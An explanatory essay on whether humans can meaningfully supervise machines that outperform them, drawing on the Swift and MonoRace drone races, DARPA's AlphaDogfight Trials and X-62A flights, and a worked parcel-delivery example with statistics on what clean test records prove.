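# Human supervision of machines that outperform people: drone piloting and other safety-critical tasks

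## What it means to supervise a machine that outperforms people

In human supervision of a machine, also called human oversight, a person watches an automatic system at work and can change or stop what it does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which someone is assigned to monitor the system and intervenes to reduce the risks of using it. Researchers have studied such jobs for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. The job is easiest to justify when the supervisor could do the work at least as well as the machine.

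Drone racing is a case where that no longer holds. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that beat three world champion pilots in 2025. It is flown by a small neural network that sends commands to the motors 500 times a second. If someone watching hesitates for one second while the drone is at its top speed of about 100 km/h, the network sends 500 commands and the drone flies 28 metres. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) notes the irony that engineers build such systems to overcome the imperfections of human experts, yet the same experts end up overseeing them.

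A learned controller is software that steers a machine using a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation, found through training. The racing drone's policy takes an estimate of the drone's position, speed and orientation from a separate vision system and returns a command for each motor. The drone's builders did not write instructions for when to bank or how hard. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program attempts the task repeatedly, a formula called the reward function scores what happens, and the training procedure shifts the policy slightly towards whatever scored well. They did this in simulation, where crashes do no damage and a simplified model of the physics runs very fast. Guido de Croon, one of the builders, spoke of "millions of tries" in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*.

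A controller is superhuman if it does better than the best people on a stated measure, under stated conditions. Lap time around a set of gates in a hall is one measure, but a record lap doesn't prove that the controller can set a parcel down in gusty rain without hurting anyone. A controller's operating conditions are the range of lighting, hardware, weather, opponents and events in which engineers have trained or tested it. Nobody yet knows how well it performs outside that range.

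### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human role have long been used in the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, sorts robotic weapons by whether they fire only on a human command, fire while supervised by an operator who can override them, or fire with no human input. These categories apply to any machine. A person is in the loop when the machine cannot act until that person has acted or approved. A person is on the loop when the machine acts by itself and the person can intervene. People are out of the loop when nobody can intervene while the machine acts.

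In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) use "human in the loop" more broadly, to mean any individual involved in a particular algorithmic decision. Their examples include the airline pilot who takes over from a failing autopilot. Under the narrower definition, that pilot is on the loop.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose resolving the confusion by classifying the person's role by its causal effect rather than its position relative to a loop. In effect, the test is what happens if the person does nothing. The role is constitutive, or "in the loop", if the process cannot produce any output without the person's contribution. It is corrective, or "on the loop", if the process produces its output anyway but the person could have prevented or changed it.

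Baum and Laux treat the move from approval to veto as a change of kind, though it can look like a small adjustment. On a well-known scale of automation, it is one step among several: at one level the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at the next level up the human has a limited time to veto it. If the supervisor looks away for ten seconds, the machine waits under the approval rule but goes ahead under the veto rule.

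This test depends on the supervisor's position, not their diligence. A supervisor who must click "approve" before every action is in the loop even if the click is a reflex. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that an approval step passed as a matter of routine provides no oversight. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for a person on the loop who has prepared for the job and can substantially reduce the risk.

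A supervisor in the corrective role who watches a sound flight and does nothing makes no difference to that flight. Baum and Laux do not regard the watching as idle, since the supervisor would have stopped a bad flight. But then the whole value of the job lies in what the supervisor would have done if the flight had gone badly, and a log of uneventful flights looks much the same whether the supervisor was alert or asleep.

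Corrections also differ in timing. Baum and Laux call supervision synchronous if the person can step in before the output takes effect, asynchronous if the person reviews the record afterwards and changes how the system will behave in future, and anticipatory if the person sets limits before the system runs and revises them with experience. A reviewer who holds a day's decisions and releases them the next morning is still supervising synchronously despite the delay, because none of the decisions takes effect until it is released.

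One person can hold several of these positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example, a car asks its driver to confirm each lane change, which puts the driver in the loop. The car reroutes around traffic jams unless the driver overrules it, so the driver is on the loop for the route. In an emergency, the car brakes too fast for anyone to correct, so the driver has no real-time role in the braking, but a driver who can adjust the trigger distance can influence it beforehand.

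A drone's operation can be divided in the same way. A person who must press a button before take-off is in the loop for the launch. Once the drone is in the air, that person is on the loop for the flight and can still end it. For any single motor command, which is replaced after two thousandths of a second, everyone is out of the loop. The question "is there a human in the loop?" can therefore be answered only for a specific process. A supervisory role can also be mostly nominal. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop.

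An override is any human intervention that replaces or stops the machine's action. It can be a takeover, in which the person steers the machine, or an abort, in which the person sends it to a safe state, such as landing or hovering, without steering it. A takeover needs a competent pilot at the controls, while an abort needs someone who can recognise trouble and press a button in time.

The person at the screen does not have to do all of this. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight: real-time oversight of single outputs; systemic oversight, in which developers follow the system's behaviour across many tasks and retrain or redesign it; and compliance oversight, in which an officer enforces regulations and contracts. An organisation that says "a human supervises the system" may mean any of these.

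### What the supervision is for

A person's position in the process does not determine what the person is there to achieve. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who insist on a human in the loop rarely say what they want the human to do, so nobody can judge whether the human is doing it. They list nine possible roles. The expected ones include correcting errors and acting as a backstop when the machine breaks down. Others include giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the people it affects, taking the blame, slowing the process down, and preserving a job. Several of these roles have nothing to do with accuracy, and a regulator might want one of them even if performance suffered somewhat.

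For a machine that outperforms people, it helps to separate three purposes: better results, responsibility, and the choice of goals.

Most people think the purpose of supervision is better results, with the supervisor catching the machine's mistakes so that accidents are fewer or milder. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three versions of this, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, the person takes control when the machine fails or reaches the edge of its competence. In error detection, the person has to identify the inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. In synergy, the person intervenes on the wrong actions and leaves the right ones alone, so that the pair does better than either would separately. Leaving the right actions alone becomes important when the machine outperforms people, because a supervisor who interrupts good flights can cause accidents. In principle,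 one can test whether supervision improves results by comparing the harm with and without the supervisor.

A company might also care about responsibility, even if the number of accidents stayed the same. If a drone falls on someone, people want a person who can fairly answer for it. Philosophers and lawyers discuss this as meaningful human control, which is roughly control strong enough that the machine's conduct follows human reasons and a person can fairly answer for it. In *Don't blame me*, a study of people overseeing a simulated delivery drone, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) treat responsibility separately from performance. On the account they use, a person bears moral responsibility for a crash only if the person caused or contributed to it and understood why it was happening and how to prevent it.

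The two purposes can conflict. Designers can make the drone safer by greying out the dangerous options on the supervisor's screen, but each option they remove leaves the supervisor with less influence on what happens. At the extreme, only one button remains, and the person who presses it becomes a scapegoat if something goes wrong. Sterz and colleagues see less conflict. They argue that a supervisor can reduce risk only with causal power over the system, sufficient knowledge of the situation and self-control, which are also the conditions of moral responsibility. In their view, an effective supervisor is a morally responsible one who also has the right intentions. The positions are compatible because the safety gained by greying out options comes mostly from the software, not from the supervisor.

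Even when a machine flies better than people, people still have to choose its goals, which in a learned controller they do by writing the reward function. During the competition, Bahnam and colleagues trained several networks with different rewards and training settings, trading speed against robustness, and sent the fastest one against the human pilots. That was sensible for a race, but TU Delft, the builders' university, notes that the same methods could aim at saving energy or at safety. A delivery service would have to weigh minutes saved against noise over gardens, battery wear and the risk to people underneath, and training cannot determine how much each should count. Deciding this is anticipatory work in Baum and Laux's terms, and it doesn't require quick reflexes because people do it before the flight and again afterwards, when they review the records.

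The law may require a supervisor whatever the company thinks. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists legal reasons for oversight alongside practical and ethical ones. A legal duty binds the company, but it doesn't give the supervisor a further purpose, since lawmakers presumably wanted the supervisor to achieve something.

People who argue about supervision often confuse one purpose with another. Proof that supervisors miss most failures would be a strong argument against keeping them to improve results, but it would not weaken the case for having people choose the goals. Likewise, wanting someone to be accountable is not evidence that this person prevents crashes.

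### A company with 100,000 flights a year

In this invented example, a company delivers parcels by drone. A learned controller flies all 100,000 flights a year, and its manufacturer describes it as better than any human pilot. A supervisor watches each flight on a screen showing the drone's camera picture and instruments. Supervisors are "on the loop", meaning that they do not approve individual manoeuvres but can take over with hand controls or press a button that makes the drone land.

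A fault that occurs once in 10,000 flights will occur about ten times a year across the company, often enough to hurt someone. Yet a supervisor who watches twenty flights a day would encounter it about once in 500 working days. Because supervisors cost money, the directors must decide whether to keep them at their screens, give them some other role, or let the drones fly unwatched.

The directors have nine questions to work through, and the order matters because an early answer can make a later question pointless. For example, if no override could improve on what the controller does, there is no safety reason to ask how fast the supervisors react.

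1. How good are learned controllers at flying, and in what ways do they fail?
2. Does the controller outperform people in all the conditions the company will meet, or only in those where somebody has tested it?
3. Would overrides reduce the total harm, once the directors count the sound flights that supervisors interrupt as well as the failures they catch?
4. Can a supervisor notice a failure and act on it in the time available?
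5. After a year or two of watching, will the supervisors still be able to fly?
6. Could the company supervise its drones in some way that does not depend on human speed or piloting skill?
7. If the supervisors turn out to add no safety, is there another good reason to keep people in charge?
8. What do the applicable rules require, whatever the directors would prefer?
9. Given all of that, in which role, if any, would a person's supervision of these flights still be meaningful?

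## How learned controllers beat champion drone pilots, and how they lose

The directors first asked how well learned controllers fly and how they fail. Drone racing offers unusually good evidence because races are timed, the course is fixed, the opponents are professionals, and organisers can give people and computers almost the same aircraft. Human pilots wear a headset that shows live video from the drone's camera. They steer a quadcopter, a drone with four propellers, through a series of square gates at speeds that can exceed 100 km/h.

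For years, autonomous drones were much slower than human pilots. Bahnam and colleagues give a top speed of 0.6 metres per second, a slow walking pace, for the first autonomous races in 2016. Three years later, a team from Delft won a million-dollar prize with an average speed of 6.8 metres per second, but its drone couldn't beat a human pilot, as Pressman reported in *First Ever Pro Drone Race Gave an A.I.-Piloted Aircraft the $1 Million* (2019). Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues note in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) that the top two entries in 2019 took almost twice as long as a professional pilot. Their drone, Swift, raced three champions in 2022 and won most of the races. MonoRace, the Delft drone with the 500 commands a second, followed in 2025 on a course that its builders did not control.

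### From the camera to the motors

Swift, like MonoRace, keeps its vision software separate from the network that steers.

Swift first estimates its position by visual-inertial odometry. Software tracks how details in the camera picture shift from one image to the next, and combines this with readings from an inertial measurement unit, a sensor for acceleration and rotation. The estimate is accurate over short distances, but it drifts as small errors add up. To correct the drift, a neural network finds the corners of the gates in the picture. The computer has a map of the track, so it can calculate the camera's position from where a gate's corners appear in the picture. A Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for merging uncertain estimates, then combines this position with the drifting one, giving more weight to the more certain of the two.

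The merged estimate goes to the control policy, a small two-layer neural network. The network outputs a total thrust and a rotation rate around each axis, the same commands that human pilots give with their sticks. A conventional onboard flight controller converts these commands into motor speeds.

MonoRace flew in the Abu Dhabi race on a drone supplied by the organisers, which had only a single forward-facing camera and an inertial measurement unit. The organisers banned external tracking systems and did not let teams measure the track precisely. The camera takes 90 pictures a second, and the software crops each one to the area where it expects the next gates. A neural network marks the pixels that belong to a gate. Another program fits straight lines to the edges of the marked area and takes the points where they cross as the gate's corners, which works even if the marked area is ragged.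 It discards corners that lie too far from where the current estimate puts them and calculates the drone's position from the rest. A Kalman filter then combines this position with the inertial readings.

By the time the computer has processed a picture, the drone has moved. The filter therefore applies each position measurement to the moment the camera took the picture, then adds the inertial readings that have arrived since. In a simulation with a delay of 17 milliseconds per picture, this cut the typical position error from 29 centimetres to 10. The gates have openings 1.5 metres wide, so an error of 29 centimetres leaves the drone much less room to pass through.

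The control network has three layers of 64 neurons each. Its input is 24 numbers, including the drone's position, speed and orientation relative to the next gate, the location of the gate after it, and the speeds of the four motors. The network controls the motors directly, without a conventional controller in between, so it can take a motor from zero to full throttle in two thousandths of a second.

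Live Science reported that MonoRace flew without a preloaded map of the course, but although MonoRace needed no map of the hall, it used the known coordinates of the gates to calculate its position. *Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)*, a page by the competing team MRS, confirms that entrants had track maps in advance. Neither Swift nor MonoRace has been shown to race through a course it knows nothing about.

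### What the training rewards

The reward function for both drones pays mainly for progress towards the next gate. In MonoRace's training, the network earns this amount in every simulated time step:

progress reward = λ × min(d_before − d_now, v_max × Δt)

Here d is the distance to the centre of the next gate, λ is a weight the builders choose, Δt is the length of a step (a hundredth of a second) and v_max is a speed cap. A drone that flies straight at a gate at 20 metres per second gets 20 centimetres closer in each step. With a cap of 10 metres per second, the reward would count only 10 of those centimetres, so flying faster than the cap would add no reward. Bahnam and colleagues used the cap to obtain slower, safer networks.

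A reward for distance produces speed because reinforcement learning normally gives less weight to rewards that come later. A slow drone covers the same distance in a lap as a fast one, but it scores lower because it makes its progress later.

The rest of the formula is a possible bonus for passing a gate and a set of penalties. The network loses points for spinning quickly, passing a gate off-centre or letting the next gate get more than 60 degrees from the camera's line of sight. Swift also earns reward for keeping the next gate in view, because its position estimate gets worse when no gate is visible. The Delft team added a penalty for abrupt changes in the motor commands after an early network kept switching the motors between minimum and maximum until they overheated.

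A crash deducts a fixed number of points, and hitting a gate also ends the attempt, so the network loses the points it would have earned on the rest of the course. Training therefore settles on the amount of risk that earns the most points on average, and a tighter line through a gate can be worth an occasional collision. The builders set this trade-off before the race. Neither reward includes a term for the opponent or for winning.

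### From simulation to a real drone

A policy that flies perfectly in simulation can crash a real drone, because the simulated physics is never quite right. The Delft team had run into this problem in earlier work with the European Space Agency, whose researchers had developed similar networks for steering spacecraft. According to ESA (2025), they first trained the networks to imitate a mathematically optimal controller. The networks worked in simulation but crashed real drones, and no refinement of the drone model closed the gap. Switching to reinforcement learning made the networks more robust, but they still had to be prepared for physics that the simulator gets wrong.

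Kaufmann and colleagues measured the simulator's errors and corrected for them. They flew Swift round the track while external motion-capture cameras recorded its true position. Then they compared the recording with the position that Swift's software had estimated and the movement that the simulator had predicted. The errors in the position estimate varied from flight to flight, so the researchers modelled them with a statistical method that generates a range of plausible errors. The errors in the physics were largely repeatable, so the researchers could reuse those from the most similar recorded moments. They added both corrections to the simulator and trained the policy further. During the races Swift used only its own sensors, not the external cameras. The corrections are specific to the place, track, drone and sensors, so a new venue requires new recordings.

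The Abu Dhabi hall had no motion-capture system, so Bahnam and colleagues trained their networks on a wide range of simulated drones. At the start of every simulated attempt, the program randomly changed the drone's thrust, drag, motor response and other properties. For most of the competition networks, most properties could vary by 40 or 50 per cent in either direction. Researchers call this domain randomisation. Because the drone changes with each attempt, a network has to correct for what the drone is actually doing rather than learn how one particular drone responds. For example, it has to command more thrust when the drone is climbing too slowly. If the simulated drones differ enough from each other, the real drone's behaviour falls within the range the network has trained on.

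On MonoRace's fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds differed from the simulator's standard values, at times by more than 30 per cent, but the drone stayed stable. Varying the simulated drone's properties widely during training also makes a network more cautious, because one that must cope with a weak motor leaves more room in turns. When the builders trained their fastest network, they narrowed the variation for some properties, to as little as 15 per cent.

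They also compared simulated flights with real ones. In 100 simulated runs per network, with all properties varying by up to 30 per cent, each network finished about nine times in ten. The average simulated times closely matched the real ones. The simulated crash rates were less accurate because the simulator did not properly reproduce the vision software's mistakes. If a manufacturer offers the directors a million simulated flights as proof of safety, those flights may therefore be weak evidence about crashes, even if they predict speed well.

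Some of the adaptation took place at the venue, where the team recalibrated the camera because its flexible mount shifted after impacts and repairs. An error of two degrees in the assumed camera angle spoils the position estimate. The team flew the track with one of its safer networks, then ran a program to find the camera angles at which the calculated gate outlines best overlapped the gates in the recorded images. In simulated tests, this method recovered the true angles to within a degree on average. A person organised the process, but the calculation needed only the drone's own recordings.

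### Swift's 25 races

Kaufmann and colleagues raced Swift against three champions: Alex Vanover, the 2019 Drone Racing League world champion; Thomas Bitmatta, twice winner of the MultiGP International Open World Cup; and Marvin Schaepper, three times Swiss champion. A professional pilot designed the track, which had seven gates and a 75-metre lap in a space 30 metres square and 8 metres high. The three men had a week to practise on it, and their drones matched Swift's in weight, shape and propulsion. The first drone to complete three laps won. A pilot could continue after a crash if the drone still flew, and if both drones crashed out, the one that had got farther won.

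Swift won 15 of its 25 races against the human champions, winning 5 of 9 against Vanover, 4 of 7 against Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Schaepper. Its best race time was half a second faster than the best human time, set by Vanover. Eight of its 10 losses followed a collision, four with the opponent and four with a gate. In the other two, the human pilot was faster.

The researchers also collected more than 300 laps per contestant from practice and racing. Swift's lap times were lower on average and varied less than any pilot's. Part of that difference arises because pilots decide on each lap whether to push for speed, and they have no reason to when they are testing a racing line or protecting a lead.

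### Abu Dhabi, April 2025

The Zurich researchers who built Swift controlled the hardware, the track and the conditions of their races. TU Delft stresses that in Abu Dhabi the organisers did. The competition took place on 11 and 12 April 2025, although Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* puts it in November. The course had 11 gates, and drones had to fly it twice. After separate contests for autonomous drones and human pilots, the best of each met in a knockout tournament, with one heat per round. These are the official times from MonoRace's three heats, with the times that its opponents set in their other heats:

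| Round | MonoRace | Opponent | Opponent's time | Opponent's other heats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | 17.18 s | Vicent | none | none |
| Semi-final | 16.59 s | Killian | none | 24.07 s and 19.71 s |
| Final | none | Yuki | none | 23.06 s and 20.74 s |

A missing time almost certainly means the drone did not finish the course. The Korean team KAIST also has no time for its heat against a human pilot. The team's paper, *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (Azhari, Han and colleagues, 2025), reports that its drone got through 8 of the 22 gates in that heat.

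None of MonoRace's human opponents recorded a finishing time against it. In the first two rounds, MonoRace won by completing the course when the other drone didn't. It was probably the faster drone anyway. The best human time in the published results, set in a heat between two people, is 19.14 seconds, about two and a half seconds slower than MonoRace's semi-final time. The pilots may have crashed because they were trying to keep up with a drone they could not match at a safe speed, but the times alone aren't enough to confirm this.

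Neither side recorded a time in the final. Bahnam and colleagues report the win without explaining how the organisers decided it. Under the rules of the Zurich races, the drone that had got farther would have won, and Abu Dhabi may have had a similar rule. Robin Ferede, one of the builders, told ESA that their drone "crossed the finish line first" in the tournament against the world champion. His account is hard to reconcile with the official results of the final, unless he was thinking of an earlier round.

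The Delft team's other flights show how reliable its networks were. Each network is named after its fastest time in whole seconds. M23, the most reliable, completed 38 of 43 flights, and most of the five failures came from development work or hardware trouble. M17, which won the time trial for autonomous drones, finished five of seven. M16 flew the semi-final and the final. A parcel company making 100,000 flights a year could not accept M23's failure rate of about one in nine, as a racing team can. But its drones would also fly far more gently, so it is unclear how much a racing record shows about their reliability.

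### Abu Dhabi, January 2026

The second championship, which AETOSWire dates to 21 and 22 January 2026, had the opposite result. TU Wien Informatics, whose students entered a team, says all the autonomous teams flew identical drones and could change only the software. TII Racing, the team of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, flew the fastest autonomous lap in 12.032 seconds. The Delft team was second with 12.832 seconds, according to DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones* (2026).

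TII Racing's autonomous drone then raced Minchan Kim, the human world champion, in a nine-heat final. The score was 4 to 4 when the autonomous drone clipped a gate in the last heat and could not recover, and Kim won. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes how Kim often let the autonomous drone lead early on and flew clean, controlled lines behind it until it crashed. DroneDJ reports that Kim was already ahead in the last heat when the autonomous drone hit the gate, but Dajani says he was following at a distance to stay out of its turbulence.

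Nine heats are a fairer test than one, and the score of 5 to 4 suggests that the two were close to equal. But Kim may not have beaten a learned controller in the strict sense, because it is unclear from the race reports which kind of controller flew in the final. *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone from the same institute that finds the gates with neural networks but uses a conventional controller to follow a path calculated in advance. In the institute's own experiments, a human pilot had also won head-to-head, with a best lap of 5.04 seconds against 5.60. To make that comparison fair, the researchers had fitted the pilots' drones with lead-filled copies of the computer and camera so that they weighed the same as the autonomous one.

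Kim's win seems to be the latest public race between a person and an autonomous drone, as of December 2026.

### Where the machines gain time

One of Swift's advantages is its faster reaction time. Kaufmann and colleagues report a delay between sensing and acting of 40 milliseconds for Swift and an average of 220 for expert human pilots. At 100 km/h, a drone travels about 1.1 metres in 40 milliseconds and 6.1 metres in 220. This difference matters as much to a supervisor who has to intervene as to a racing pilot. Swift left the starting podium 120 milliseconds before its human opponents on average, accelerated harder and reached the first gate at a higher speed.

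Swift and the human pilots each had an advantage in sensing. Swift could measure acceleration and rotation directly, whereas a pilot on the ground can't feel the drone move and has to infer its motion from the video. But the pilots' cameras delivered 120 images a second, while Swift's delivered only 30.

Swift also turned more tightly. The hardest part of the Zurich track was the split-S, in which the drone flies through an upper gate and then dives in a half-loop back through the gate below. The champions were faster at the beginning and end but slower overall, because Swift took a tighter path with less overshoot. Kaufmann and colleagues hypothesise that Swift was faster because it plans further ahead. Research indicates that human pilots plan up to one gate ahead, while reinforcement learning can favour an action that loses a little time now but saves more later. The researchers also observed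 that people turn the drone towards the next gate earlier than Swift does, possibly out of a habit of keeping it in view. Swift could fly part of a turn without seeing the gate, using its other sensors.

Swift had the highest average speed and the shortest path over the whole race, although it was not faster everywhere on the track. Its average thrust and power show that it stayed closer to the motors' limit. MonoRace takes this further by controlling the motors directly. A conventional flight controller becomes unpredictable when the motors are close to their maximum, where a racing drone spends much of its time.

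### Why the machines crash

Many of the crashes that the teams explain began with a wrong estimate of the drone's position. MonoRace's network was trained on exact positions and, as its builders acknowledge, treats every estimate as exact. Commands that would be sensible at the estimated position can therefore send the drone into a gate.

For example, MonoRace's motors could produce thrust of up to 7 times the force of gravity, and with vibration added, the readings sometimes passed the accelerometer's limit of 16 times gravity. Beyond that limit, the sensor returned erratic values rather than staying at 16, and the position estimate went wrong within moments. This caused both of M17's crashes. To correct for it, the team calculated the expected acceleration from the motor speeds and the physics model, and used that value whenever the sensor differed from it too much. M17 completed all three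 of its flights with the correction and two of four without it. These numbers are very small, but the team also replayed the data from a crashed flight, and the corrected estimate showed the drone heading for the gate it hit.

The camera also failed, because its long cable on the organisers' drones bent under load and picked up interference from other components. Across ten recorded flights, the share of corrupt pictures ranged from 8 to 75 per cent. MonoRace could complete the course with half its pictures corrupt, because the software ignores corners that don't fit its current estimate and relies on the inertial readings until a good picture arrives. With 75 per cent corrupt, it flew more than 25 metres without a usable picture, got through one gate and hit the next. In another flight, the camera stopped working altogether and the drone crashed.

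Unfamiliar surroundings cause similar trouble. Azhari and colleagues found that their gate detector was unreliable at first in Abu Dhabi, partly because the hall looked different from the tracks where they had collected training pictures. They had also shortened the camera's exposure to reduce blur, which made the pictures darker and the gates harder to find. They got the detector working by adding new pictures day after day. At a later event, a University of Illinois team's software worked in the first tests on the organisers' drone, but the delays in the sensor data varied too much and the drone crashed on a test flight, according to Coordinated Science Laboratory's *Illinois team looks forward to future after Abu Dhabi Autonomous Drone competition*.

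Other aircraft are the next big cause of losses. Four of Swift's ten losses involved a collision with the opponent, which Swift could not detect. MonoRace could not detect other drones either. In a 2025 race between four autonomous drones, it started first, came up behind slower drones that it would have had to lap, and flew into one. In the second group of four that day, no drone finished. A year later, Dajani watched another four-drone race in which two drones hit gates almost at once, a third spiralled off course and the fourth completed the track. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the TII team, told Dajani that even without a collision, the disturbance from a nearby drone can upset another drone's sensors until it loses control. Her team trains for such disturbances but sometimes discovers a problem only after the flight.

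Finally, some crashes happen because a team flies its drone faster than it has tested. Azhari and colleagues raised their drone's maximum speed from about 12 to 14 metres per second for a last attempt in the time trial. The first lap was a second faster than their best, but the drone strayed farther from its planned path and hit the twelfth gate in a sharp turn. Their drone followed a precomputed path instead of a learned policy, so crashes of this kind are not limited to learned controllers.

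### What people still do better

Kaufmann and colleagues call human pilots "impressively robust" because they can hit something at full speed and, if the drone still works, fly on and finish the race. Swift was not trained to recover from crashes. Al Shehhi gave the same explanation for the result in 2026, saying that Kim fell and was able to carry on, but her own team's drone could not.

Human pilots also adapt to what they see. A pilot who practised in the morning can race under evening lights. Swift's vision software relies on the track looking as it did in training, and can fail if it doesn't, while MonoRace depends on rectangular gates. Bahnam and colleagues point out that a person can fly through a gate of a different shape without any training. Both teams think that more varied training or a redesigned vision system could overcome these limits. There has already been progress on lighting.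 The Delft team randomly altered the colour, brightness and blur of its training pictures, and Bosello and colleagues report that their drone worked under several kinds of lighting.

Human pilots can also adjust their risk to the state of the race. With a clear lead, they can slow down to make sure they finish. Swift flew for the fastest expected time whatever its opponent did, so it may have risked too much when it was ahead and too little when it was behind. Kim took advantage of this in Abu Dhabi. He could let a faster drone go in front because he only had to keep flying until it hit a gate.

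## Testing the claim that the machine always wins

The manufacturer says its controller is better than any human pilot, and it can probably show the directors an impressive record. The directors should first count the trials, then find out what stayed the same across them, because the record is evidence only about those conditions. Finally, they should ask whether winning those trials has much to do with safety.

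### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that a controller fails on a share p of its flights, and that the flights are independent, so the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of one clean flight is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean flights in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would be a remarkable fluke. Statisticians usually reject any failure rate that would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. They call the highest remaining rate the 95 per cent upper bound:

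(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is very close to 3/n.

For a machine that has won 5 games out of 5, the upper bound on its loss rate is 45 per cent. A machine that loses 45 per cent of its games would still win its first five about one time in twenty. Longer runs bring the bound down slowly:

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | The same rate per 100,000 flights |
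|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 45,000 |
| 20 | 14% | 14,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

If the manufacturer has made 1,000 test flights without a crash, the true number of crashes in a year of 100,000 flights may be close to zero, but the test flights alone can't rule out about 300. A single crash in the tests would raise that upper limit to about 470. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 flights would not show up in nine out of ten test programmes of this size.

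The manufacturer also claims that its controller is better than people, so the directors need a crash rate for human pilots as well. Suppose that human pilots would crash on 50 of every 100,000 parcel flights. They would then have a 60 per cent chance of completing 1,000 flights without a crash, so a clean record of that length would be little evidence that the machine is better.

The formula also assumes that flights are independent, and test flights often aren't. If the manufacturer flew all 1,000 on 20 days, it tested the controller in only 20 days' weather. For a fault that appears only in certain weather, the number of trials is closer to 20 than to 1,000, and 20 days without a failure are consistent with failures on one day in seven. Separately, if the manufacturer retrains the controller after 900 flights, only the remaining 100 test the new version.

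### Five wins in a simulator

One of the best-known perfect scores by a machine came in 2020 at the AlphaDogfight Trials, held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters in dogfights, or close-range fights. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) explain in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that the trials were meant to explore whether AI could learn basic fighter manoeuvres. A program by the contractor Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", five fights to none, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the event.

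Five wins are consistent with a loss rate of up to 45 per cent, even against the same pilot. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's program, the runner-up. It also won 5–0 against a human, a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. But when the team tested this version against three other programs, in 100 fights each, it lost 15, 26 and 16 times. The program that beat it 26 times was one of the three simpler policies that the team had combined to build it. Some of these fights began with the Lockheed program in a bad position, so the numbers don't translate directly into a loss rate against people, but they show that the result depends on the opponent and the starting position.

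The AI also had information that a pilot would lack. According to Pope and colleagues, the simulator supplied the other aircraft's exact position, speed, orientation and turn rate, as well as its "health", meaning how much more damage that aircraft could take. The data had no sensor noise, and the program could act on it 50 times a second. In a real dogfight, a pilot has to judge most of these things by eye, often while looking backwards under heavy acceleration, and has no gauge for the damage to the other aircraft. Lockheed's team left handling imperfect information to future work.

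The trials also took place in a setting that was unfamiliar to the human pilot but in which the program had trained. GTRI, Georgia Tech's research institute, points out that fighter pilots don't typically train in virtual reality and that the outcome might have been different in their own environment.

The computer chip could also affect who won a fight. Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same input, produced outputs that differed by about a millionth when it ran on another type of graphics processor. They suspect that the processors round numbers differently. These differences recurred 50 times a second and could grow enough to turn the program's win into a loss, or the reverse. The team dealt with this by cutting off the extra decimal places during training. A manufacturer that changes a drone's onboard computer should therefore repeat its tests, even if the network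 is the same.

### Winning and flying safely

A simulated aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent within a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away, rather than by firing shells. The damage accumulated faster at close range. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or if it went below 1,000 feet. If neither had lost after five minutes, the fight was a draw.

Under these rules, flying straight at the opponent and shooting first is a good tactic. Heron's program won that way, though GTRI notes that fighter pilots don't typically take such shots. Two aircraft that fly at each other may also collide. Lockheed's team built two policies specifically for shooting, and their reward functions penalized flying too low but not coming too close to the other aircraft. The human opponent had spent a career flying within the rules of combat training and safety guidelines, including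 those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. Defense News reports that the programs in the 5–0 simulations had not yet learned to follow those rules or guidelines.

A program can win more often by ignoring something that matters outside the contest. This isn't a defect if people care only about the contest, but a parcel company doesn't race its drones. Its best choice might be a drone that would lose every race but keeps away from people and lands gently when a motor fails.

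The directors should therefore ask for details of the failures as well as a score. Two controllers that each complete 99 flights in 100 are not equally safe if, when they fail, one lands on the nearest lawn and the other falls onto the pavement. A useful record would list injuries, damage, forced landings and near misses per 100,000 flights, along with where the flights took place. Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than accidents, so a test programme of realistic size might contain some.

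### The X-62A and the switch that nobody used

Tests in real aircraft followed the simulation within a few years. The US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California operates the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16 that software can fly. The jet made 21 test flights with AI between December 2022 and September 2023, and spent two weeks of the final month flying practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the testers started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, with the jets within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

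On-the-loop safety pilots sat in the X-62A with a switch that could disengage the AI. Kohler said they never had to use it during the dogfights.

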